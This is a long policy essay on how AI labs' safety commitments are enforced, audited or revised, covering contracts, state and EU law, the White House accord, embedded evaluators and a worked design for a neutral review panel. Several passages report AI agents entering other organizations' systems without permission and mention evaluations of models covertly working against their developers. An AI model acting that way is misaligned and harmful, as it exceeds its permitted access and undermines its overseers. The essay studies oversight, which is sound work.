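In October 2025 OpenAI gave up the power to decide alone when it had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). Under the terms that Microsoft (2025) published, an independent expert panel would have to verify OpenAI's declaration. The panel's job was simpler than judging a full changed-circumstances claim, because the contract specified both the event and its consequences. But a declaration would have freed OpenAI from some expensive promises, so without the panel OpenAI would have been judging its own release.

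### What a declaration of AGI was worth

For years, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces this arrangement to 2019, when OpenAI planned to license only some of its "pre-AGI" technologies to Microsoft.

The October 2025 agreement lowered the stakes, because Microsoft kept its rights to models and products through 2032 even if AGI arrived earlier. AGI would still have ended:

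- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and the exclusive right of its Azure cloud service to offer other companies access to OpenAI's models
- the agreement under which OpenAI shared revenue with Microsoft
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030.

If OpenAI owed Microsoft a fifth of its revenue and was earning $30 billion a year, ending the agreement one year early would have saved it $6 billion. Windows Central mentions claims that OpenAI had considered declaring AGI prematurely, based on a coding agent. Microsoft had the opposite incentive, and it had leverage. According to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to restructure and could have lost as much as $10 billion if it didn't finish restructuring by the end of the year.

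Microsoft's announcement does not name the panel's members, explain who would appoint them, or set out the test they would apply. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and experts could easily disagree about whether a system meets that definition. Willison cites a December 2024 report that the contract defined AGI differently, as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for OpenAI's earliest investors. A panel could have tested that more easily, although it would still have been judging a forecast. In February 2026 the two companies announced that the definition and the process were unchanged.

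Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote the deal. OpenAI's payments now run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and Microsoft has a non-exclusive license through 2032. Willison and The Decoder both conclude that the AGI clause is gone. The panel apparently never had an AGI declaration to verify.

Fixed dates probably suited both companies better because, as with the expiry dates on FTC orders, nobody has to prove that anything has changed. But people outside the contract might have wanted a reasoned public ruling on whether AGI existed, and they had no say when the two companies dropped the panel.

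### California's thirty-day rule

Public law can protect people who have no contract. California's SB 53 comes closest to dealing directly with changed safety promises. Since 1 January 2026, it has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation.

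The 30 days begin when the developer makes the change, so a company that weakens a safeguard on 1 March can wait until 31 March to explain why. OpenAI's memorandum with California, by contrast, requires 21 days' notice before certain changes to its structure.

A duty to publish a justification also doesn't require the justification to be good. Suppose a developer cuts its testing period in half and explains that a rival has released a dangerous model without safeguards. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. If the rival's model did have safeguards, the attorney general could sue, and a judge might have to decide whether the developer had reasonable grounds for its claim. If the claim was true, the attorney general could not use SB 53 to argue that the developer had seen the problem coming, had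 helped to cause it, or could have managed with a smaller cut. A court could therefore rule on whether circumstances had changed, but probably not on coverage, cause or relief.

The penalty is also small. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum for one violation is 0.2 percent of that revenue.

California's SB 53 may not require companies to justify changes to their best-known promises. OpenAI has written a Frontier Governance Framework for SB 53 and the EU's law, separate from its Preparedness Framework, which contains the exception for careless rivals. Anthropic also has a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company that amends only its voluntary policy can argue that it owes California no justification.

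A developer can also narrow a promise by interpreting it, without arguing that circumstances have changed. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without protections that OpenAI's framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, and that the wording was ambiguous.

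The reported allegations in California's lawsuit of November 2026 concern whether OpenAI kept its safety promises, not whether it was entitled to revise them.

Some of the evidence would still matter in a changed-circumstances case. The Los Angeles Times quotes Bonta's office calling the July attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the attorney general also noted that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. If OpenAI ever claimed that its models' new abilities had made an old safety promise unworkable, the state could use the same evidence on coverage.

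OpenAI replied that every major lab has identified this problem, which resembles Akorn's argument about industry-wide difficulties. A judge would want to know whether OpenAI had done worse than its peers. Bonta counts 80 known incidents at OpenAI, while Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models entered other organizations' systems without permission. The two figures probably measure different things, and Anthropic's is self-reported.

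### New York, Illinois and the compliance audit

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows California's model of published frameworks, incident reports and enforcement by the attorney general. Lawfare notes that both laws spare companies with annual revenue below $500 million. New York can penalize repeat violations more heavily than California, but in both states a developer can relax its framework without the state's approval.

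Illinois goes further and will require outside audits. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. From 1 January 2028, the law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries of them.

A compliance audit can miss a weakened promise. Suppose a framework requires 60 days of testing before each release, and the company cuts this to 20 days in March 2028. An auditor who arrives in June will look for 20 days of testing, find them, and report that the company complied.

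An auditor could do much more if the company used an escape clause instead. For example, if OpenAI relied on its exception for careless rivals, an auditor could check its evidence about the rival. But if auditors scrutinize exceptions and not amendments, companies will have a reason to amend.

Audits also need confidential evidence. AVERI, a research institute that Miles Brundage founded after leading policy research at OpenAI, endorsed the Illinois bill and argues that credible audits require deep, secure access to non-public information. Secrecy can also protect the auditor's tests. MINT Lab describes a pilot in which, according to three Google DeepMind researchers, Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts, so it can't prepare its model for them.

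Two California bills from 2025 dealt with who should certify or audit AI. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models and given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. A certifier that could withdraw its certificate would have had a reason to examine any weakening of a developer's safeguards. AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors and let people report misconduct by them. Registration could help a developer's critics trust the auditor, but it would not have required the auditor to examine why a promise had changed.

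Private certifiers may also compete for business by being lenient. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has proposed a federal system for rating and assigning evaluators to prevent "evaluator shopping". Within six months of the rules taking effect, developers would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* presents this as going beyond the laws of California and New York.

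### What the European Commission can examine

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had stronger powers than any American state. It can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose AI models, test the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

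The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their legal duties, also covers changes to safety frameworks. Developers that sign its safety chapter, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have, must write a framework and send any update to the Commission's AI Office within five business days, including a record of how and why the framework changed. The AI Office therefore gets an explanation much sooner than California does, and it has the power to check the facts behind it.

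If a developer told the AI Office that its old tests no longer worked, independent experts could run those tests to check. Their results would be neutral evidence on the first part of a changed-circumstances claim. The Commission would then have to decide whether the developer still assessed and reduced its risks as EU law requires, but not whether the developer deserved release from a stricter promise.

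A developer that had promised more than the law required could drop back to the legal minimum. The rule in *Rufo* guards against this for consent decrees, but EU law gives voluntary safety policies no such protection.

### Deceptive promises and the FTC

The FTC can act against a company that misleads consumers about something that matters to their choices. A safety promise could qualify, for example if a business bought access to a model because its developer had promised to test it in a particular way.

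The easiest case for the FTC is a promise that was false when the company made it, or that the company secretly stopped keeping. A company that openly changes its policy is harder to accuse of deception, at least toward customers who sign up later. The FTC has sometimes protected earlier customers. In 2004 it accused Gateway Learning, the seller of the Hooked on Phonics reading program, of treating customers unfairly by changing its privacy policy and applying the new terms to information it had already collected, and the company settled.

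That reasoning could protect a customer who had already handed something over in reliance on a promise. It is much harder to apply to the general public, who may be harmed by a dangerous model but have never bought anything from its developer. The FTC would also judge whether customers were treated deceptively or unfairly, and could win a case without establishing whether competition or new technology had made the promise too hard to keep.

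The FTC has opened an industry-wide investigation of AI labs, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the federal Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump created in October 2026 to keep the United States ahead in AI. The force's leaders answer to Trump and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Ferguson is independent of the companies, but his second job gives him a reason to care about their success. The FTC had already dropped its Rytr order under the same administration.

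### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to monitor their models, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, have an independent external auditor or evaluator check it too, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that Trump called the voluntary accord morally binding, but that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

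Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that each company finds its own auditor, because the accord does not provide for a government-appointed one or set a single testing method. The auditor reports to the board committee. None of the four layers includes a report to the public.

An auditor working on these terms would check whether a company's controls work, not whether the company should be allowed to remove one. If the company removed a control, the auditor would have less to check. A board committee might want to know why the company removed it, but the committee would be in the same position as the boards that already approve changes to safety frameworks.

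The government pressed the companies to move quickly. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report of 4 December 2026 in The Jerusalem Post, the companies agreed with the White House to hire an auditor by 31 December and to aim to have their board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027.

The government may also want to check the results for itself. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, suggests that auditors could report to boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance and pursue enforcement. He said "We're not just going to sit around" and wait for companies to report that they had done their work. An official with that power could ask why a company had dropped a commitment, though Kupor did not specifically propose this.

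### Who chooses the embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators work inside a company for weeks or months, with more employee-like access than ordinary outside testers get. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to such a program in September 2026, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

The companies choose their own outside evaluators. Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic pays for the work directly. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since their partnership was announced in December 2025. Anthropic's own proposal for federal law would require developers to use an evaluator with no financial ties to them. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter setting minimum conditions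 for embedded evaluation, and the evaluators behind it argue that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the lab. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would cover their own costs.

The right to publish was harder to settle. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks say that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. By 8 October Anthropic appeared to have changed its position for some evaluators. It told Reuters that those it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it does not seek approval over a report's full text. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose that it made major redactions.

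OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on 16 November, the day California sued it. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of the terms, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes further limits.

| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports; OpenAI selects the staff they can speak with |
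| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed scope, which is narrower than it had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of model behavior | Six weeks; no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish findings |

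None of these projects is meant to check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, as Mowshowitz observes, let alone whether it has good reasons to change them. Some of their results could still serve as evidence. If OpenAI announced that it had to drop a safety threshold because its tests could no longer measure it, Transluce might already know whether the tests really had that limitation.

The restrictions on talking to employees would be a bigger problem for a review of OpenAI's motives. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from staff conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The judge in the Manhattan hospital case had staff notes that were produced under a court order, and did not need the hospital to confirm their contents.

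Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx's complaint that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. That is a fair defense of a pilot, and the assessors get access to unreleased models and training data that outsiders rarely see. Their access is still well short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September.

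Reuters reports that the companies have discussed barring an evaluator embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. This would help protect trade secrets. But if a company wanted to relax its safeguards because its rivals were careless, an evaluator who could see inside only that company couldn't check the claim about its rivals.

Better access would not remove every doubt, because the science of testing AI is immature. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, explains that researchers may not learn much from test results about a model outside the settings they tested it in. An evaluator may therefore have to report that the evidence does not settle whether a safeguard is still needed. Whoever decides the claim will then need a rule about which side the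 uncertainty counts against.

### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, investigate how its AI agents had behaved. They published their report in late August, about five weeks after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role on 21 July. That is well within the FTC's time limit for deciding a petition, so an outside investigation can be fast enough to suit an AI company.

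The researchers were originally due to spend two days on site but spent six, over three visits. Reuters reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They found the gaps only because they knew the material well, and if they had stopped on schedule, they would have worked from an incomplete record.

Three people worked on site for six days. They did not have time to read everything, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A changed-circumstances claim would probably involve far less material. Board papers, financial forecasts, test results and offers from investors might fill thousands of pages, but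 a small human team could read them, and a single judge handled a large record of this kind in *Akorn*.

OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from the published report. The researchers also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings, said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they acknowledged that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction.

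A judge does not have to worry about whether a company will use them again. But the power to compel evidence does not guarantee a better record, as California's complaints about OpenAI's answers to its subpoenas suggest. The three researchers had no such power, yet they obtained detailed transcripts because OpenAI wanted their help. METR is now investigating Anthropic's incidents too, again at the developer's invitation.

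## What a neutral review of an AI lab's claim could look like

No existing body has the job of deciding whether an AI lab may drop a safety promise because conditions have changed. But researchers and campaigners have published designs for several related bodies, and a working review could borrow most of its parts from those designs.

### Published proposals

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an outside firm check whether a lab follows its own safety framework. In the least demanding version, an accounting firm reads organization charts, board minutes and similar documents. The lab acknowledges that a review took place but need not delay anything, whatever the firm finds. In the most demanding version, accountants and technical experts also examine the lab's systems every year, and the lab holds back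 certain releases until it complies in key areas. In both versions, the reviewers accept the framework as written and do not ask whether the lab had good reasons for changing it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should use confidential information to verify a lab's safety claims and to judge its practices against regulations and industry best practice. The paper grades audits by how much confidence they justify. At the top grade, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, which the paper concedes nobody can yet do. Several contributors work for organizations that might carry out these audits, so they have an interest in the demand for them.

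A lab could also set up an AI ethics board. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lists the choices involved: the board's responsibilities, legal structure, members, resources and way of making decisions, including whether those decisions bind the lab. A board with binding power over amendments could rule on a claim that circumstances have changed, but the lab making the claim would have designed the board.

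The closest proposal came from California. In December 2025 Poornima Ramarao, whose son Suchir Balaji had worked at OpenAI and died in 2024, filed a ballot initiative with the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. Ballotpedia (2025) reports that the first version would have let a new state board reverse a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit company. The amended text, Ramarao's *California Charitable Fraud Prevention Act* (2026), described a seven-member Charitable Trust Oversight Board and would have covered research charities that had converted or moved substantial assets into a business. That description fits OpenAI but not Anthropic, which was never a charity.

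A company under this board would have needed the attorney general's written consent, and approval from both the board and a court, to change its agreement with the attorney general, after at least 60 days' public notice. The board and the court would have assessed whether the change was consistent with the charitable mission, without having to decide whether circumstances had changed. The draft treated changed circumstances as a reason for the board to update its standards when they no longer protected the mission well enough.

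The initiative never reached the voters because it lacked enough signatures. It needed 546,651, according to the California Secretary of State, and Hackeling (2026) announced on 14 August that it had fallen short, in *County Clerk/Registrar of Voters (CC/ROV) Memorandum #26212*. A second proposal, from Alexander Oldham, would have created a commission to approve AI companies' plans for benefiting the public and any substantial expansion of their systems' abilities. Ballotpedia's *California Establish Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission Initiative (2026)* records the proposal's withdrawal in February, three weeks after the state cleared it to collect signatures.

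### What starts a review, and who may object

Reviewing every amendment would give the reviewers far too much to do. Homewood and colleagues counted twelve companies that had published safety frameworks by May 2025. If each amended its framework as often as Anthropic did in the months after February 2026, the reviewers would face almost 130 reviews a year, many of them about wording.

Letting the lab decide which amendments are serious enough would solve that problem but create a worse one, because the lab could describe a weakened promise as a clarification. A fixed list of reviewable changes, like the one in OpenAI's agreement with California, is more predictable, but a lab can avoid review by making a change the drafters forgot to list. The safest arrangement is probably to make the lab publish every change a week or two before it takes effect and let the reviewer examine any that might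 weaken a safeguard. This would briefly delay even harmless edits.

A neutral review also needs someone who can object. Under Ramarao's draft, any California resident, as well as donors and current or former employees, could have sued to enforce the law. They would have had to give the board and the attorney general 60 days' notice, and could not have gone ahead if either was already pursuing the same case. A successful plaintiff would have kept 25 to 50 percent of any penalties. The draft would have removed the standing problem OpenAI's critics faced, but also attracted competitors and people looking for a payout.

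A cheaper option is to let anyone submit evidence but appoint one advocate to argue for the beneficiaries. The advocate would need a salary, access to the confidential file and a right to appeal. That expense is most worthwhile when the lab and the official agree, as Rytr and the FTC did.

### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

A lab that picks its own reviewer can pick a lenient one. In treaty conciliation, each side appoints two members of the commission, but that method requires an organized opponent, and the public is usually not organized.

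Ramarao's draft relied on elected officials instead. A committee of nine would have kept a list of at least thirty qualified people. The governor and the attorney general would each have appointed two board members, and three other state officials would each have appointed one, normally from that list. The draft excluded anyone who had worked for a covered company in the past five years, held its shares, or received more than $10,000 from it in a year. It also barred members from taking money from a covered company for three years after leaving the board.

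Rules like these deal well with financial conflicts, but they exclude many of the people who understand the work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialized evaluators of frontier AI employ only a few hundred people full-time, and many other experts own shares in the labs. They would bar shareholders from leading an audit but let recent lab employees do narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction. They would also train academics to do the work. Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing an accounting firm that knows how to run a compliance review with an evaluation firm that knows AI.

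Reviewing a changed-circumstances claim takes fewer specialists than auditing a whole company. A panel of three might be enough, such as a retired judge, a security engineer and an AI evaluator, with some staff. The shortage of independent specialists would still be a problem in some cases. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all know OpenAI's systems well, but they depend on OpenAI for the access their current projects require.

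Payment creates a similar difficulty. Auditors in other fields often treat a client that supplies 10 or 15 percent of their fees as a threat to their independence. A firm that worked only for leading AI labs would need ten clients paying equal fees to keep each one at 10 percent, and it would struggle to find that many.

Brundage and colleagues discuss payment by insurers, a regulator-run fund, or an industry levy, but do not yet recommend one because there is little evidence on how well each works. An insurer wants an accurate estimate of the losses it covers, which may be much smaller than the harm a disaster would do to everyone else. A levy looks better for this job. If every lab pays it whether or not it makes a claim, and an outside body assigns the reviewers, reviewers do not win the next contract by ruling leniently. A reviewer might still hope for a job at the lab, so the three-year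 ban on taking the lab's money would still be needed.

Neutral review need not cost much by the industry's standards. The California Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-032* (2026) estimated that Ramarao's initiative would cost millions to tens of millions of dollars a year, possibly low hundreds of millions, with fees and penalties covering most of it. A body that only heard requests for release would have much less to do. The office also doubted whether the state and federal constitutions would allow every part of the initiative.

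### The burden and standard of proof

The lab should have to prove its claim, as a promisor does in contract law. In Ramarao's draft, a company that called a proposed standard infeasible had 30 days to submit evidence and bore the burden of proof. Showing that the standard would cost money or reduce profits was not enough. That rule concerned new standards, but it would work equally well for a request to drop an old promise.

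A lab that bears the burden of proof may have a good claim it cannot prove, especially if a rival holds the evidence. The reviewer can ease the burden by dividing it, as Vice Chancellor Laster preferred to do in the Akorn case. The lab would prove that conditions had changed and that it had tried to cope. An objector who thought a less drastic alternative existed would have to name it, and the lab would then have to show why it would not work.

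The standard of review matters as much as the burden of proof. Checking only for good faith or plain error is quick but would let many weak claims pass. It would be better for the reviewer to reach its own view on what the promise meant, whether the facts changed and whether the lab contributed to the change.

The lab's engineers deserve more deference on how to achieve a given level of protection, since they know their systems and will have to run whatever the reviewer orders. Ramarao's draft had a sensible rule of this kind, which required the board to choose the company's proposed standard if it met the board's criteria about as well as the alternative.

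### Trade secrets and reluctant witnesses

Labs have good reason to worry about giving outsiders access. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving a third party at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an Amazon Web Services insider noticed a misconfiguration during a cloud security review and later used it to access Capital One's banking data.

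Reviewers can reduce the risk by reading sensitive files in a room at the lab, with a log of everything they open. The lab can also limit the most sensitive material to one or two members of the team under a strict confidentiality agreement. If the lab refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor draw an adverse inference, which means assuming the missing evidence would have hurt the lab. They also propose sending disputes about access or redactions to arbitration.

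These measures protect the lab's secrets, but they do less to get candid answers from its employees. Employees may hold shares that would rise in value if the lab were released from its promise, and they may fear that anything they admit will appear in a later lawsuit. Confidential interviews and whistleblower protection would help, but a reviewer who lacks a court's power to compel testimony will sometimes miss things.

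AI evaluators mostly test models, but a reviewer needs budgets, emails and board minutes to decide whether a lab foresaw or caused a problem. A lawyer or forensic accountant may therefore be more useful on those questions than another machine-learning researcher. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no established practice for outsiders to assess a lab's internal processes or risk culture.

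### Deadlines, and the promise in the meantime

The objection that review is too slow for AI is strong against some designs. Ramarao's draft required three approvals to change a conversion agreement, including a court's, and set no deadline for the court. For requests to expand an AI system's abilities, it gave the board 90 days, or longer if the board explained why in writing.

A single panel could work faster, as the outside researchers did after the Hugging Face incident. Sixty days seems realistic for a claim about one promise. There would also need to be a rule for when the panel misses the deadline. Releasing the lab automatically would give it a reason to overwhelm the panel with documents, while keeping it bound indefinitely would let the panel reject a claim by doing nothing. One compromise is to count the sixty days only from when the file is complete, and to let the lab ask a court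 for a quick decision if the panel runs late.

Prior approval is the better rule for promises that protect against irreversible harm, while later review should be enough for promises such as the date of a routine report. Even a serious promise needs an emergency exception. If a lab has pledged two weeks of outside testing before any update, and criminals are exploiting a flaw in its current model, it should be able to fix the flaw at once and explain its decision to the panel within 48 hours.

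If a lab goes ahead without asking, the panel needs a way to stop it. Under Ramarao's draft, five of the seven members could have ordered a company to halt an activity for ten days if there was an imminent risk of serious harm or of an irreversible violation of its commitments. After that, only a court could have extended the order.

Speed remains a problem even with these features. A lab whose rivals release new models every two months could lose a lot of business during a 60-day review.

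### Remedies and publication

The reviewer should be able to refuse the request, release the lab completely, release it from part of the promise, or suspend the promise for a fixed time. Ramarao's board could have attached conditions when it approved an expansion, such as extra monitoring, limits on who could use a system, or an outside audit. Partial relief takes longer to design and someone has to enforce it, but it lets the reviewer accept a good argument without giving the lab everything it wants.

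The penalty for ignoring a refusal also needs care. Ramarao's draft set a maximum of $5 million for violating a conversion agreement, which a large lab might treat as a business expense. But a company that failed to repair a serious breach could also have had to pay at least the value of the equity its nonprofit had received, which for OpenAI's foundation would have been roughly $167 billion at the end of 2025. An official choosing between a trivial penalty and a ruinous one may not enforce the rule. Daily fines that rise over time would be more credible.

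Publishing a detailed ruling can help thieves, but the next lab learns nothing from a bare result. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and publishing a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. For a changed-circumstances claim, the public version should at least state and explain the reviewer's answers on change, coverage, cause and relief. Ramarao's board would also have had to explain, when it adopted a standard, why it had rejected the alternatives. This is worth copying, because a promisor's reasons usually look strongest when nobody mentions the alternatives.

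### Directors' duties and the fear of fewer promises

Directors may object that the law makes them responsible for running the company and that they cannot hand this duty to a panel. The objection has some force against a panel with power over a lab's entire safety policy, but much less against an agreement to keep one specific promise until a panel rules. Companies often sign contracts that later become inconvenient, and Tyson had to complete its purchase of IBP even after it had changed its mind.

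The other worry is that labs will promise less if their promises bind them. Ramarao's draft might have encouraged this, because it treated a company's written public statements about benefiting humanity as enforceable commitments. A cautious lawyer would have told the company to stop making such statements.

Binding review may be worth having even if it leads fewer labs to make promises. Suppose ten labs would make a pledge they could drop at will, and four would keep it under pressure. If only six labs signed under binding review but five kept the pledge, the public would be slightly better off. If only three signed, the public would be worse off. Nobody has the data to say which outcome is more likely.

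A fair way out of a promise should make labs more willing to sign, just as escape clauses make governments more willing to join trade agreements. It will not persuade a lab that wants no obligations at all. Only a legal minimum that applies to every developer can bind such a lab.

### Four possible forums

| Forum | Main strength | Main weakness | What it would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court, under a contract or charitable restriction | It can compel evidence and enforce its ruling | Somebody with standing has to sue, and judges may lack technical knowledge | A named beneficiary or advocate, independent experts and an early hearing |
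| Attorney general with notice rights | The office represents the public and can investigate | It can settle without deciding the claim, and it has political interests | A duty to publish findings on the claim |
| Standing expert panel | It can work quickly and build up experience | It has only the powers that a contract or statute gives it | A binding agreement, levy funding and a court behind it |
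| Trust with a veto | It can see secrets and act before a release | It relies on management for information and may share the lab's view of its mission | Outside evidence, published reasons and a veto over changes to its own powers |

Courts can rule faster than AI companies might suppose. Akorn got a ruling a little over five months after it sued, but that is still too long for many decisions about releasing a model.

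An attorney general can act for the public but can choose how far to pursue a matter. LAist reported that after OpenAI's restructuring, Bonta promised to keep "a close eye on OpenAI". That promise did not oblige his office to publish its conclusion and reasons the next time OpenAI wanted a change.

The best design probably combines these forums. A lab would sign a contract with the attorney general, or with a nonprofit set up for the purpose, agreeing to send any request for release to a standing panel. The panel would decide the claim, and a court would enforce the decision and hear appeals on points of law. OpenAI already has an agreement with California that a court can enforce, so the two sides could add OpenAI's safety framework and a panel to that agreement. Anthropic could adopt part of this design by giving its trust a veto over amendments to its safety policy and requiring the trustees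 to wait for an outside report before they vote.

### A worked case

Suppose a lab pledged in 2025 not to release any model that could break into well-defended computer systems until the lab had strict protection against theft of the model's weights, the files that store what a model has learned. The pledge requires isolated computers, two people's approval for any access to the weights, and a yearly break-in test by outsiders.

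In April 2027 the lab has one such model ready and a stronger one due in the summer, but has not met the standard. It says two rivals have released similar models without this protection, and asks to drop the standard entirely. Under its contract with the attorney general, the request goes to a panel of three, which has 60 days to decide. The promise stays in force until then.

| Date in 2027 | Step |
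|---|---|
| 5 April | The lab files a complete request with sworn evidence and publishes a version without trade secrets |
| 12 April | The panel's members disclose any conflicts, and either side may challenge them |
| 26 April | The public advocate and anyone else who objects must respond by this date |
| 27 April to 14 May | The panel reads records at the lab, interviews staff and tests the models |
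| 17 May | The panel sends its draft findings of fact to the lab and the advocate |
| 24 May | Both sides must submit corrections by this date |
| 4 June | The panel publishes its decision and reasons |

To check whether conditions have changed, the panel needs evidence about the rivals. Rival A lets anyone download its model's weights, so it clearly does not protect them from theft. The panel's engineers give Rival A's model and both of the lab's models the same 100 hacking tasks. Rival A's model completes 43, the lab's finished model 41, and the lab's stronger model 70. The engineers also have to test for other dangers, because two models can be equally good at hacking but very different at, say, biology. In those tests, they find no important difference between Rival A's model and the lab's finished one.

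Rival B keeps its weights private. Its published framework does not include the standard, and it declines to tell the panel whether it follows something similar in practice. An adverse inference would make no sense, because Rival B is not asking for anything, and the lab would benefit if the panel took its competitor's silence as a sign of poor security. The burden of proof is on the lab, so the panel disregards the lab's claim about Rival B. Published compliance reviews would make such gaps rarer by giving competitors some evidence about each other's safeguards.

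To assess coverage, the panel reads the pledge, earlier drafts and the board minutes from 2025. The pledge does not mention rivals, but the minutes show that a director asked what the lab would do if somebody published a comparable model, so the board foresaw the possibility. That could defeat the claim under the law of treaties, but the parties to this contract agreed that the panel may grant release when a promise can no longer serve its purpose, even if the lab foresaw the risk. Drafters should decide whether foreseen risks can justify release when they write the promise, because afterwards each side will prefer the rule that helps it.

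To assess cause, the panel looks at security budgets, hiring records and internal emails about the launch schedule. It learns that the lab spent $15 million of the $40 million it had set aside to meet the standard, and moved some of its security engineers to a product launch. These decisions did not cause Rival A to publish its model, but they badly weaken the lab's argument that it could not have met the standard in time for the stronger model.

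To decide whether to grant relief, the panel needs suppliers' quotes, installation schedules, and estimates of both the lost sales and the harm a theft could do. It releases the finished model from the standard, but not the stronger one, because a thief who stole the finished model would gain little that Rival A does not already give away. The lab's engineers say a different computer design would protect the weights just as well as full isolation would, and would take four months to install instead of eight. The panel accepts their judgment on the condition that the lab passes the outside break-in test before it releases the stronger model.

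The panel also specifies that the release ends if the lab upgrades the finished model beyond the abilities the panel tested. It bases its written reasons on Rival A's published weights, so that another lab cannot simply cite this release as its own changed circumstance. Otherwise each lab could cite the previous lab's relaxed standard to justify relaxing its own a little further.

The lab will probably still be unhappy. It has to hold its stronger model until about October, while Rival B can release an equally strong one in the summer with security that nobody outside Rival B has checked. The panel has no power over Rival B, which never made the promise.
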